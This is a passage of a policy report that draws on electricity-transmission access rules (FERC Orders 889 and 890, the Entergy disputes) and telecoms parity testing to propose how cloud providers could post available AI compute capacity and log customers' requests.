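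A refused customer may still be able to buy non-firm service, which the utility can interrupt more readily. Utilities must treat the capacity benefit margin as zero when they calculate non-firm capacity, so the cautious estimate leaves 170 megawatts of non-firm capacity for sale. Because it can be interrupted, this service is useful for selling surplus power a day ahead but is a poor basis for a ten-year contract to supply a city.

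Entergy proposed to set aside 2,900 megawatts of capacity for imports at the connections with its neighbours. FERC provisionally accepted the proposal and ordered a hearing. The parties had been calling this reserve both "available transmission capacity", which means capacity for sale, and "capacity benefit margin", which means capacity withheld from sale.

The path method also simplifies the physics. Electricity spreads over all the lines between two points rather than following the route in a contract, so a sale from east to west may load a bottleneck far to the north. Some utilities therefore treat each bottleneck as a "flowgate" and calculate its available flowgate capability (AFC), which FERC describes as the capacity over a flowgate that is available beyond existing uses.

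This is more realistic, but it requires more assumptions, such as how much opposing flow to count. Suppose a flowgate can carry 400 megawatts, and the utility expects flows of 380 megawatts in one direction and 80 in the other. Opposing flows cancel, so if the utility counts all of the opposing flow, the net load is 300 megawatts and 100 are free. If it counts none, because those sales might not happen, only 20 are free. A sale that sends a quarter of its power through the flowgate could therefore be as large as 400 megawatts under the first assumption, but only 80 under the second.

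### What FERC changed in 2007

Ten years after Order 889, FERC's *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2006) proposed an overhaul, partly because opportunities for discrimination remained and a lack of transparency made the rules hard to enforce. It also cited the industry's continued lack of a consistent method for measuring available transfer capability (ATC), which meant that each utility could use its own method to calculate the ATC figures it had been publishing for a decade.

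FERC adopted the overhaul as Order 890 in February 2007. According to a later order reproduced by the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), which writes the industry's business standards, FERC concluded that inconsistent and opaque calculations created the potential for undue discrimination. FERC had found that utilities could favour themselves, and it did not need to measure how often they had done so. Utilities and other commenters disputed parts of the remedy, but none disputed the finding that ATC needed reform.

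*Order 890 Identification of NAESB Standards Development Tasks, Planning* (McQuade and York, 2007) reproduces many of the order's instructions, which cover nearly every term in the formula.

- Utilities had to develop a consistent way of deciding how much capacity to set aside for their own customers.
- FERC listed the permitted uses of the reliability margin, such as errors in demand forecasts and changes in which lines are running. It also called for standards on when companies could draw on the capacity benefit margin, and for a way to audit its use. FERC expected clearer purposes to "virtually eliminate" double-counting between the two margins.
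- Each utility had to describe its calculation method in its tariff, the terms of service that FERC approves, and post the mathematical algorithms on its website. FERC rejected a proposal to let tariffs merely refer to industry standards, because it wanted to hold utilities to their own stated methods.
- Neighbouring utilities had to exchange the data that went into their models, including planned outages and existing reservations.
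- Utilities had to post how many requests they received and rejected from affiliates, and the same for everyone else. They also had to post their demand forecasts alongside actual daily peaks, so outsiders could see whether a utility habitually overestimated its own needs.

Order 890 also addressed delay, since a study that takes a year can defeat a customer as surely as a refusal. Each quarter, utilities must post how long their studies took, with separate figures for affiliates. If more than 20% of studies for non-affiliates are late for two quarters in a row, the utility must also post how many employees it has assigned to the work and how many hours each study takes. For persistent lateness, the revised model tariff introduced a charge of $500 for each day that a study is overdue. This is small for a large utility, which could easily gain more from a long delay to a rival's power plant.

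FERC declined to require independent bodies to oversee the calculations because it thought common, transparent methods would leave utilities too little discretion to discriminate. Customers could bring any remaining complaints case by case.

### Which rules govern the calculation today

Part 37 requires a utility to consistently apply the method referenced in its tariff, but does not prescribe a single formula. The utility must base its calculation on FERC-approved reliability standards, industry business standards and current industry practice. The calculation must also be transparent, reflect expected conditions and outages, and not discriminate unduly. FERC last amended this section of the rules in 2021.

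NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets the reliability standards, and NAESB sets the business standards. Order 890 directed utilities to modify the ATC reliability standards through NERC within 270 days of the order's publication. According to a later FERC decision, FERC approved a set of six reliability standards in November 2009, more than two and a half years after the order. FERC's *Order No. 676-E* (2009) aligned the business standards with them.

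The common standards still let utilities calculate spare capacity in different ways. NERC developed three methods, and its *Summary of Directives in FERC Orders 890 and 693* (2007) explains that they treat a utility's own customers differently "for logistical reasons". An overseer could check whether a utility had followed its chosen method, but comparing spare capacity between utilities was harder. Discrepancies could be obvious where two utilities shared a connection, and FERC's *Order No. 890-C* (2009) recalls an earlier clarification about coordination between neighbouring utilities, so that both would post matching figures.

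FERC has also narrowed utilities' discretion in calculating total capacity. A line can carry more power in cold air than in hot air because cold air cools it more, so a utility that applied a hot-summer rating in March would understate the line's capacity. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* requires utilities to adjust their ratings for air temperature and use the adjusted ratings for transmission service up to 10 days ahead.

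Utilities still ask for exceptions to the posting rules. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts Arizona Public Service Company's Proposal to Adopt Flowgate ATC Methodology* (2022) describes the utility's request to switch from a path method to a flowgate method and to stop posting total transfer capability. FERC allowed the switch but refused to waive the posting requirement. Without the total, customers would see how much capacity was for sale but not how much the utility had subtracted to reach that figure.

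### Ten years of disputes at Entergy

Entergy designed its lines, which cover parts of Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, to connect its own power plants with its own customers. From the late 1990s, independent companies built about 17,000 megawatts of new plants in the region, where Entergy owned more than 30,000. Many of the new plants could produce power more cheaply than Entergy's old ones, but they needed a way to get it to customers.

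FERC's *Order Conditionally Approving Independent Coordinator of Transmission Filing* (2006) traces the dispute to 2002, when Entergy proposed a new way of calculating how much power each plant could send. FERC allowed the change in 2003 but required reports. FERC's auditors then examined six months of results and found software bugs, models containing reservations from the wrong dates, and criteria that Entergy had applied to some plants but not others. Entergy had, or may have, wrongly granted or denied hundreds of requests.

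Some of the incorrect figures were too high and others too low, and the errors affected Entergy's affiliates as well as its rivals, so they are weak evidence of deliberate favouritism. But Entergy had not accurately recorded which study it used for each request, or why it refused service, so the auditors lacked records that would have helped them distinguish bias from incompetence.

By the time the audit came out in December 2004, Entergy had switched to flowgates. FERC worried that the new method was opaque enough to let Entergy favour its own plants, and ordered Entergy to explain its assumptions, including how it treated opposing flows. FERC found Entergy's first answer insufficient. Customers complained that they had lost access since the change and could not tell why Entergy had refused them. They also alleged that Entergy's assumptions were too conservative and that its tool for checking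 capacity gave wrong results.

FERC ordered a trial-type hearing into these claims but put it on hold three months later because Entergy had offered to bring in an outside coordinator. The coordinator would calculate flowgate capability, run OASIS and decide who got service. An association of large electricity users objected that a coordinator would not solve the problem. According to FERC's *Order on Petition for Declaratory Order* (2005), the association argued that Entergy should join a regional grid operator, and that any coordinator should at least have the power to investigate and revise Entergy's data.

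FERC approved the coordinator in April 2006. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a regional grid organisation, took on the job that November, according to its *FERC ICT Quarterly Performance Report* (2011). In April 2007, FERC canceled the hearing on the customers' claims in its *Order Denying Rehearing and Canceling Hearing* (2007).

The electricity users were right about the data. SPP made the decisions using models and numbers that Entergy supplied. Entergy sent these twice a day and they went straight into the calculations, so SPP could look for mistakes only after the results were public. SPP could recommend corrections, but Entergy did not have to make them quickly. A monitor that relied on inventory files prepared by a cloud provider would be in the same position.

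An audit that FERC published in October 2010 found that, from November 2006 to July 2010, Entergy had filed 66 reports describing 106 flowgate-related errors. The auditors found another 20 errors that Entergy should have reported. SPP had disclosed 18 of these in its own reports, and nobody had reported the other two. Entergy was supposed to report errors within 15 days of discovering them, but took 80 days to report one that affected two flowgates.

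Entergy's own quality checks were unreliable. It had no record of checking the data on 20 days and could explain only two of those gaps, which it attributed to a hurricane. The checks could not detect certain errors, so SPP or customers had to find them. Even the reports that Entergy filed on time were often useless to customers. In one, Entergy wrote that several flowgates had the wrong direction setting but did not identify them.

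A separate error resembled the cautious estimate in the table. Entergy held weekly auctions in which independent plants could bid to supply its customers. For almost four months in 2009, the auction model set the flexible capacity that Entergy needed for reliable service 600 megawatts too high. The auditors concluded that the way Entergy modelled this need may have limited other companies' ability to compete.

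The auditors believed that the data errors had "frustrated and hindered equal access" to Entergy's grid, but did not accuse Entergy of making the errors on purpose. Entergy disputed many of the facts but agreed, at least in part, with all 32 recommendations. One was that future error reports should state each error's cause, duration, and effect on posted capacity and customers' requests, and name any customers known to have been affected.

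### Did posting or independent operators open the grid?

In much of the United States, utilities still own their power lines but have handed control of them to an independent grid operator. The operator owns no power plants, so it gains nothing by keeping a cheap one off the grid. It decides which plants run, generally starting with the lowest offers, within the limits of what the lines can carry. A plant can therefore reach customers without first persuading a competitor that there is room for its power.

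Perhaps these operators opened the grid and OASIS contributed little. The Entergy case supports this view. In November 2012 the Justice Department disclosed that it had been investigating whether Entergy used its control of the lines to exclude rivals with efficient plants. In particular, it was examining whether those rivals could get the long-term firm transmission they needed to sell long-term power. The department had not found Entergy's justifications persuasive. The disclosure came 16 years after Order 889 and six years after SPP took over decisions on transmission requests.

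The department preferred a structural solution. Entergy had committed to joining MISO, an independent operator based in the Midwest, and to selling its lines to a company that owned no power plants. The department said its concerns would be resolved if Entergy did both. Entergy joined MISO in December 2013, but the sale fell through.

The department's statement is an enforcer's judgement about an investigation that never went to trial, and it concerns a single utility. In it, the department predicts better access but does not measure it. The $1.4 billion in customer savings from joining MISO is also a prediction, made by Entergy. Joining changed both who chose which plants to run and who planned new lines, so even if access improved afterwards, that would not show which change had caused it.

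Entergy was also not a fair test of Order 890, because the 2010 audit covered a period that began before the order and ended only eight months after FERC approved the common standards for calculating ATC. The errors are good evidence that an outside coordinator cannot fix a calculation if the owner controls the data, but much weaker evidence about whether FERC was right in 2007 that common methods would make independent oversight unnecessary.

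Some of the complaints may have been caused by a shortage of capacity. FERC's 2006 proposal also listed congestion and a failure to build enough infrastructure among the obstacles to customers' use of the grid. If 500 megawatts of plants want to use 200 megawatts of capacity, even a perfectly fair owner has to refuse most of them. Posting the available capacity can help show whether the shortage is real, but more plants will get access only if someone builds lines or runs the existing ones differently.

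Comparing refusals before and after 1996 cannot settle the matter, because utilities did not have to post counts for affiliates and other customers until Order 890. Similarly, FERC had planned to judge the coordinator at Entergy partly by whether flowgate data became more accurate after the coordinator arrived, but Entergy had not tracked its errors before then. To find out whether a compute-access obligation worked, a legislature would have to start collecting data on refusals and waiting times before the obligation took effect.

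The two explanations also overlap, since Order 890 applies to independent grid operators as well as utilities. OASIS gave customers and auditors dated figures and requests to check, which they would need no matter who ran the lines. At Entergy, the coordinator's published reports exposed most of the errors that the company had failed to disclose. Publication was most useful there when someone other than the owner was also reporting, and it would probably have been more useful if SPP could have checked the data before the figures were posted.

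## Publishing available compute capacity

Compute has no equivalent of OASIS. Customers, researchers and traders infer what capacity is available from booking tools, scores, test requests and prices, but these sources cannot show whether a provider treats its customers alike. A proper public record would need a precise unit, a formula that is hard to manipulate, and rules about who may see which figures.

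### Signals of availability in 2026

A booking service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the nearest thing to a timetable of free accelerators. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, customers can see when GPU machines will be free and book them up to eight weeks ahead. Bookings can last up to six months, and AWS places the machines together on a fast network. One booking can cover up to 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, and an organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine.

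Customers can see when linked accelerators are available through the AWS service and act on that information. But a developer that wants 4,000 GPUs on one network cannot use the service. AWS also decides how many machines to offer through it, so a customer who finds no machines for March cannot tell whether the region is full or AWS has kept free machines for another use.

Providers also rent out surplus machines as "spot" capacity, at discounts of up to 90%, on condition that they can take the machines back. The spot price, which researchers once treated as a sign of scarcity, no longer follows availability closely because providers have changed their pricing. AWS and Microsoft's Azure publish scores from 1 to 3 for how likely a customer is to get spot machines. *KubePACS* (2026), a paper on assembling clusters from spot machines, reports a 24-hour test of these scores in four AWS regions,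 with requests for 50 machines at a time. Where the score was high only for a single machine, AWS often supplied fewer than 10 of the 50. Google Cloud releases no record of spot availability, according to *Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (2026).

Outsiders can test availability themselves. *SkyNomad* (2026) requests a GPU machine in each region every two hours and shuts it down immediately if it starts. *Ding-Dong Ditch* (2026) describes a cheaper technique that sends several requests at the same time and keeps no machines running. Sending several requests can also provide an estimate of how much capacity is free, whereas a single request shows only whether a machine is available.

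An overseer could use these probes to check a provider's own figures, since the probes test what the provider's software grants. They work only for small amounts of interruptible capacity, because nobody can order a 4,000-accelerator cluster every two hours to test whether one is available. A successful spot request also doesn't prove that a provider lied when it told another customer it was full. The machine may have been a spare or part of another customer's idle booking, and the provider could not have promised either to anyone for six months.

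Prices are the signal investors watch most. The draft method for CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) averages the hourly price of a single H100, an Nvidia GPU, rented on demand from 15 smaller providers. It excludes the largest clouds, which a compute-access obligation would mainly concern. Most rental business is in longer contracts with privately negotiated prices, which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A newer hourly index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines such surveys with prices from large clouds, small clouds and marketplaces.

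Compute Desk (2026) builds its indexes from private deals for bulk reserved capacity. On 3 December it announced that futures based on four of these indexes had begun trading on an EU-regulated venue. CME Group (2026), the Chicago exchange company, had planned to launch its own GPU rental futures on 5 October. It postponed them while the US futures regulator finished a review, which the regulator then extended to 9 November, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026).

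Better price data would help an overseer check whether an affiliate pays less than the market rate, but a price index does not include quantities of compute. SemiAnalysis explains that providers fix their on-demand prices and change them only occasionally, so the share of machines in use is a better guide to demand. A provider could go from having a third of its accelerators idle to having none idle without changing its posted price. If the price does rise, an overseer cannot tell from the price alone whether customers want more compute or the provider is withholding it for its affiliate.

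### What each posting should specify

A customer needs to know the type of accelerator, the location, the size of the linked cluster, the start date and the duration. A posting of "11,000 accelerators free" would leave out most of this. A useful entry might list 3,000 B200s (a newer Nvidia GPU) on one network in northern Virginia, available from 1 March for up to six months.

Providers sell capacity by region, a group of data centres in one area, and a region can contain several separate training networks. The regional total is enough for a customer running many small, independent jobs, but for a large training run the provider has to give the size of the largest block of capacity that shares a fast network.

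The capacity available to a customer depends on the length of the rental, because accelerators that are free today may already be booked for later. Suppose 11,000 are free in March, but another customer has booked 9,000 of them from 1 June. A six-month rental starting in March can have only 2,000. The amount available for a period is therefore the lowest amount free on any day within it. A provider can easily block long rentals under this rule, because booking capacity internally for a single week in June makes it unavailable for the full six months.

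### How to calculate free capacity

For one type of accelerator, in one place, on one date:

available compute capacity = installed − out of service − committed − operating reserve

Installed accelerators are powered, connected and ready to work, so chips in a warehouse do not count. Out-of-service accelerators are broken or under maintenance. Committed accelerators are those the provider has promised to a particular outside customer or affiliate. The operating reserve consists of working accelerators that the provider holds back to replace failed ones and meet sudden surges in demand. It should be no larger than the provider can justify from its records.

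The table applies the formula to an invented region, first with a modest reserve and then with a large one.

| Accelerators | Reserve of 5,000 | Reserve of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Out of service | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Committed | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Operating reserve | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| **Available** | **11,000** | **4,000** |

With the modest reserve, a rival customer that wants 8,000 linked accelerators might expect to get them. If the largest linked block is only 3,000, the provider still has to refuse. The refusal may be honest, but it would look like discrimination to anyone who saw only the total available capacity.

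It may also result from where the provider put its reserve. Suppose 8,000 of the 16,000 working, unbooked accelerators are on one network and the rest are in four blocks of 2,000. If the provider takes its whole reserve of 5,000 from the large block, 3,000 remain there and the request fails. If it takes the reserve from the small blocks, the large one stays whole and the request succeeds. The regional total is 11,000 either way. The provider might have a good reason for the first choice, since a spare in another building cannot replace a chip that fails during a training run. But then it should be able to show that the large network needs 5,000 spares.

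The claim of a 12,000 reserve is cruder, because it hides 7,000 accelerators that the affiliate could use. A partial remedy is to let the provider lend its idle reserve only as interruptible capacity, offered to all customers at the same time. Utilities already calculate their non-firm capacity without subtracting the capacity benefit margin. In this region the interruptible figure would be 16,000 under both claims, so exaggerating the reserve would no longer give the affiliate sole use of the extra machines, although rival customers would still lose the chance of a firm contract.

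### Which entries the overseer must be able to verify

The overseer needs the records behind every line of the calculation, but some records are much easier to falsify than others. Installed accelerators show up in purchase records and power use. Broken ones should have dated repair records. An outside customer's commitment comes with a contract, and the overseer can ask the customer to confirm it.

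An affiliate's commitment may be less binding than an outside customer's. A provider could assign 8,000 accelerators to its own AI lab on Monday, refuse a rival on Tuesday and release the accelerators on Friday, at no cost to itself. AWS, by contrast, does not let outside customers cancel its bookable blocks. An internal commitment should reduce the posted figure only if the provider recorded its size and dates before the rival asked and the affiliate faces the same cancellation terms as everyone else.

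The reserve needs regular review. Under the electricity rules in the eCFR, a utility must reconsider its capacity benefit margin at least once a year and post its practices for doing so. A compute provider should also reconsider its reserve whenever it installs a new type of accelerator, since the new type may fail at a different rate.

To check the largest linked block, the overseer needs a map of each training network and a record of which machines were occupied, both as they stood on the day of the refusal. The electricity rules require utilities to date and time-stamp the information behind their figures, and a compute rule could copy this requirement directly. The electricity rules' retention period for data behind constrained paths is six months. A compute rule should require a longer one, because negotiations over a large cluster can last about six months.

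### How compute differs from transmission

Adding different accelerators into one regional total would mislead customers because, unlike megawatts, they are not interchangeable. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* gives rental prices of about $5.86 an hour for a B200 and $2.77 for an H100, and says this difference forced CME to design separate contracts for the two chips. The price ratio is not a reliable way to convert between chips, because their relative value depends on the work. SemiAnalysis found that some large models run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while H100s can still be the best value for training. Al Bayan describes a similar failure in 1999, when traders tried to create a market in internet bandwidth but struggled to agree on a standard product because quality and reliability varied so much.

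Compute supply also changes faster than transmission capacity. Utilities usually know years ahead which lines they will have, whereas Microsoft added a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in a single quarter. A posted figure for next spring therefore depends heavily on the provider's own delivery schedule. A provider could forecast a late delivery, turn a rival away, and then give the chips to its affiliate when they arrive early. The overseer should make the provider post forecast and actual delivery dates side by side, to show whether it regularly forecasts later dates than it meets.

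For large blocks, daily figures for the next eight weeks and monthly figures for the following two years would probably be enough. On-demand capacity changes by the minute, but a customer who wants one machine can request it. The provider should update its figures after each large booking. The electricity rule for constrained paths is a better model for this than the rule for unconstrained paths, because every reservation triggers an update. On an unconstrained path, a utility updates its figures only when spare capacity changes by more than 20% of the path's total. In the invented region, that threshold would be 20,000 accelerators, so the provider could rent out all 11,000 free ones without an update.

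Another difference is that physics determines where electricity flows, while a provider can move much of its work with software. It can shift small jobs onto scattered machines to clear a large block, or answer its chatbot's users from a different region. The amount of free capacity therefore depends partly on the provider's decisions. Moving work can interrupt customers, and some of them need their data to stay in one country, so an overseer could not reasonably demand that a provider rearrange a whole region for every request. It could demand that the provider apply one policy, so that if it clears a block of 8,000 for its own lab, it makes the same effort for a rival customer with a similar order.

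Finally, each cloud is a separate system, and no shared physical model limits what it can supply. Neighbouring utilities' figures for a shared connection can be compared, but a cloud has no neighbour whose figures could reveal an error. The overseer's job is easier in one respect, because it can count accelerators without having to settle arguments about opposing flows. But fewer outsiders can notice a wrong figure, so the overseer's own access to the records matters more than it did for OASIS.

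### The case against telecoms-style rules

*The European telecoms regulatory framework* (Abecassis, Ryder and colleagues, 2024), a detailed report that AWS paid the consultancy Analysys Mason to produce, argues that clouds should not be regulated like older networks. It responds to a European Commission white paper that raised the option of extending the EU's telecoms code to cloud services.

They argue that the code was meant to fix problems that clouds do not have. Europe's telephone companies began as state monopolies, and when governments opened the market, almost every household already had a line, so a new company had to win customers from the incumbent. Cloud providers instead built their business in competition with their customers' own computers. In 2023, 54% of European businesses bought no cloud services at all, and those that did could move work back to their own machines, whereas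 a telephone user could not sensibly build a private network.

Telephone networks also have direct network effects, meaning each user gains from being able to reach the others. A dominant company can exploit this by refusing to connect its network to a smaller one. A cloud customer gets no similar benefit from the provider's other customers, apart from economies of scale. Clouds also change quickly. Providers write off servers over about five years, compared with eight to ten for active telecoms equipment, and they compete by offering different products. Each EU country applies the telecoms code through its own regulator. Abecassis and colleagues expect that applying the code to clouds in this way would raise costs for those that operate across borders, and could discourage them from investing in smaller countries.

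Much of this is persuasive against the proposal they were addressing. The argument from network effects is a good reason not to apply the telephone industry's interconnection rules to clouds, but it has little bearing on a compute-access obligation, which is meant to address providers that compete with their own customers. Abecassis and colleagues accept that some providers compete with companies that build on their clouds. Their main answer is that customers can supply themselves or buy different parts of the service elsewhere.

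That answer is much weaker for AI developers in a shortage than for a business deciding where to run its payroll. In spring 2026, when SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the market, but it was also describing its own searches first-hand. The largest developers can build their own data centres, but that is generally not an option for a startup that needs a cluster within six months.

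The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, has since described the compute market in less reassuring terms. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026) gives the preliminary view that private deals between two parties account for most of the market's value, that prices vary dramatically, and that dominant companies may have significant pricing power. The CFTC asked the public for evidence on all these points, and it was deciding how to treat futures, not whether to regulate access. It also doubted that compute is yet standardised or interchangeable, which supports one of the industry's arguments.

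Providers can post each type of accelerator separately to account for differences between products, and regulators can review the rules often because equipment lives are short, so neither problem is a reason to publish nothing. The objection to separate national rules is stronger, because figures would not be comparable if a provider had to calculate free capacity differently in every country. Abecassis and colleagues also say that regulators should identify a market failure before choosing a remedy. Confidential reporting to an overseer would be a modest first step, because it would provide evidence of whether providers favour their affiliates and would not set any prices.

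### Risks of publication and who should see what

Publication could make it easier for providers to avoid competing. Suppose provider A has 11,000 accelerators free and is considering a price cut. If the postings show that B and C have nothing left, A can keep its price where it is. The postings could also help providers enforce an unspoken agreement not to undercut one another, because the others could see a sudden fall in B's free capacity and suspect that B had offered a discount. This concern is serious because three providers take about two-thirds of cloud revenue. It is probably less urgent during a shortage, when Microsoft and Alphabet openly tell investors that they are short of capacity, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand.

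Futures could also give a provider a reason to publish a false capacity figure, even if it had no affiliate to favour. The CFTC asked whether a provider could move a price index by changing its posted rates or by steering capacity towards or away from the marketplaces that the index covers. If traders also followed posted capacity, a provider could exaggerate its reserve to make compute look scarcer and push up the price.

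Exact figures can also reveal customers' plans. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 50-megawatt deal, of the kind the biggest AI developers sign, covers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. If one region's free capacity for next January fell overnight from 30,000 GPUs to 6,000, competitors could infer that someone was preparing a very large project and might well guess who. A list of exact sites would also help attackers find the clusters where developers train valuable models, and figures for spares and outages would show when a site was least able to cope with another failure.

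The simplest protection is for the provider to publish exact figures only for dates that have passed. Researchers can then study its record without learning about future bookings, and rivals find it harder to respond to a discount. However, old figures don't help a customer who needs capacity next month.

Ranges are more useful for that. A provider could report that a region has no accelerators free, up to 1,000, between 1,000 and 5,000, or more than 5,000. If the provider raised its reserve in the invented region from 5,000 to 12,000, the region would fall from the top range to the one below, but a smaller exaggeration of the reserve might not change the range at all. Customers with large orders could instead ask a yes-or-no question about whether a particular request would fit. This reveals less, although a determined competitor could work out the size of the largest free block by asking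 repeatedly. If that block is between 0 and 16,000 accelerators, four well-chosen questions locate it to within 1,000. Utilities are not allowed to restrict someone's access to OASIS merely because that person makes automated or extensive queries. A compute rule would have to be stricter, and limit detailed questions to registered customers with a plausible need.

Giving the figures only to the regulator protects secrets best but loses much of the benefit of publication. Entergy relied partly on customers to catch its errors, and customers who never see a figure cannot report that it conflicts with what a salesperson told them.

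A combination would work better than any one of these. The table shows one possible division.

| Entry | Public | Registered customers | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free accelerators, by type and region | Exact figures, three months after the date | Range for each future date | Exact figures, current |
| Largest linked block | Range, three months after the date | Whether a stated request would fit | Exact size and network |
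| Reserve | Policy, and share of installed accelerators | Same as the public | Number at each site, with failure records |
| Commitments | None | None | Each one, with the user's name and dates |
| Location | Region | Region, with the site disclosed on signing | Exact site |

Posting the reserve as a share of installed accelerators would show the jump from 5% to 12% in the invented region without revealing anything about a particular customer. The overseer's staff should have free, read-only access to the live system, as FERC's staff and state regulators have to OASIS. The affiliate's employees should have the same access as other registered customers and learn of changes at the same time. If the provider's own AI lab can see the exact inventory while its rivals see only ranges, the protections for confidential information give the lab another advantage.

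## Recording requests and testing for unequal treatment

Figures for free capacity don't show who requested it or who received it. To find out, an overseer needs the provider to log every request from both rival customers and affiliates. If the log contains enough requests, the overseer can run a parity test, which statistically compares the service the two groups receive. US telephone regulators relied on such tests from the late 1990s, and their records contain good evidence of how the tests work and where they fail.

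### What the log should contain

In the earlier example, a provider gave an affiliate a whole block of accelerators even though a rival customer had asked first for part of it. With further invented details, the two log entries might look like this.

| Entry | Rival customer | Affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| First enquiry | 12 February | None recorded |
| Complete request | 1 March | 10 March |
| Size and length | 4,000 linked, six months | 16,000 linked, three years |
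| Location | Northern Virginia | Northern Virginia |
| Flexibility | Any eastern site, or two blocks of 2,000 | None |
| Offer | 2,000 from 1 September | 16,000 from 20 March |
| Price per accelerator-hour | $3.10 | $2.40, charged internally |
| Delivery date | None, customer declined | 20 March |
| Delivered quality | None | Network speed, failures in first 30 days |
| Refusal code | No linked block free | None |
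| Manual override | None | Manager put a hold on the block, 27 February |

The override is the most revealing entry. A manager set the block aside two days before the rival's request and 11 days before the affiliate's, so the provider cannot have compared the two requests and chosen the better one. The rival's flexibility about location also matters, because if the log recorded only "4,000 in northern Virginia", the provider could refuse by truthfully saying it had no room there, even while another eastern site did.

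Refusal codes have to separate causes that call for different responses. Bell Atlantic, then New York's main local telephone company, 
used a manual called *New York State Carrier-to-Carrier Guidelines Performance Standards and Reports* (2000). It has separate codes for appointments missed because of equipment, a shortage of staff or a customer who was not ready, and another for "Company Other". A compute log should require a written explanation with any catch-all code like that, or the provider could use it for every awkward case.

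The log needs two dates for each request because the provider can otherwise choose when the wait begins. Bell Atlantic, for example, started the clock when it received a "valid" order. It rejected roughly 27% to 34% of its rivals' orders for parts of its network in the summer of 1999, according to *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999), a decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms. The rate ranged from 3% for some rivals to over 70% for others, which the FCC took as a sign that careless rivals were largely responsible. Even so, a provider can make a long wait look short by rejecting an incomplete request and counting only from the corrected one.

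Affiliates have to use the same log so that other customers' waits can be compared with theirs. Bell Atlantic sent no completion notices to its own sales staff, so regulators had nothing to compare with the notices it sent to rivals. Instead, they set a fixed target of sending 95% of notices by noon the next day. A fixed target works for a routine task. During a shortage, nobody outside the provider knows whether five months is a reasonable wait for a large cluster, but they can tell it is long if the affiliate waited ten days.

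### Requests that never reach the log

Many large deals begin with a telephone call. If a salesperson tells a rival customer that applying before the autumn is pointless, the customer may never file a request, and the provider never has to refuse one. A partial remedy is to require the provider to log every enquiry that specifies how much compute is wanted and when, and to send the customer a numbered receipt. The customer can then use the receipt to prove that an entry is missing from the log.

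Bell Atlantic's rivals had trouble proving this. AT&T, which was using Bell Atlantic's network to offer local calls, told the FCC that it had received no billing completion notice for 17% of the orders that should have had one in September 1999. Bell Atlantic's own figures for that month showed that it sent 100% of these notices on time. Both figures could be true, because Bell Atlantic timed each notice from the moment its billing system recorded an order as complete, which left out any order lost before that point. The FCC replied that AT&T's systems might be at fault, and approved Bell Atlantic's application to sell long-distance service in December.

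Rivals filed trouble reports covering 33,000 orders in November, 60,000 in December and more than 86,000 in January, according to the FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), a settlement of the investigation that followed. Bell Atlantic denied any violation but agreed to report weekly on how quickly it dealt with missing notices. The rivals' own records had pointed to the fault months before the official measures did.

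Some customers adapt to poor service in ways that hide it. AT&T and MCI, another rival, said they usually asked Bell Atlantic for dates later than the standard ones because they had trouble getting the dates they wanted. A developer who expects to wait until June may likewise ask for June, and the log will then show that the provider met the request on time.

Test requests can reveal some unequal treatment. Bell Atlantic used a program to send at least ten simulated queries of each type an hour through its rivals' connection, and the same number through its own, using the same customer accounts. Rivals' answers could take up to four seconds longer. The consultancy KPMG also posed as a rival and placed test orders. A compute overseer could use both methods for small rentals, preferably with its own software, but not for clusters of thousands of accelerators.

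Internal transfers are harder to detect because nobody files a request. For example, a provider's AI lab might finish a training run and give the 2,000 accelerators it used to another team, although a rival customer may have been waiting for them. The rule should require a log entry whenever accelerators change user or purpose, and whenever an affiliate extends a commitment that was about to end. Otherwise the lab could keep the same machines indefinitely under one old request.

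### How New York measured equal service

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to give rivals network access "at least equal" in quality to what they gave themselves. It also gave the regional companies a reason to cooperate, because they could sell long-distance calls to their local customers only after convincing the FCC that they had opened their networks. Bell Atlantic in New York was the first to succeed.

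New York's Public Service Commission required the company to report 152 measures every month. It also chose 122 for a plan under which failures triggered payments to rivals. Several of the measures would suit compute with little change:

- the average time from a request to the date the company promised;
- the average time from a request to the date it finished the work;
- the share of appointments it missed;
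- the share of new lines with a fault in the first 30 days.

An overseer needs data on both how long customers wait and how often the company misses its promised dates, because a company can keep every promise by promising late dates. In September 1999, Bell Atlantic missed the promised date on 0.03% of its rivals' orders of one common type that needed no technician's visit, and on 0.79% of its own customers' orders. Yet over the four months to September, rivals waited an average of 2.43 days for these orders, compared with 1.09 days for Bell Atlantic's customers.

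The company divided the results by product, by region and, for many orders, by whether the customer wanted one to five lines, six to nine, or more. State officials recalculated the results from raw data every month. By 2006, Bell Atlantic had become Verizon, and each rival could also obtain the data behind its own results, according to Verizon's *Performance Assurance Plan* (2006). This let rivals check the log against their own records.

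### The modified z statistic

If a provider treats everyone identically, rival customers will still wait longer than affiliates in some months by luck. A parity test estimates whether luck is a plausible explanation. For large samples, New York used the "modified z" statistic:

z = (mean wait of rivals − mean wait of affiliates) / [s × √(1/n<sub>r</sub> + 1/n<sub>a</sub>)]

Here n<sub>r</sub> and n<sub>a</sub> are the numbers of rival and affiliate requests, and s is the standard deviation of the affiliates' waits, a measure of how widely they vary around their average.

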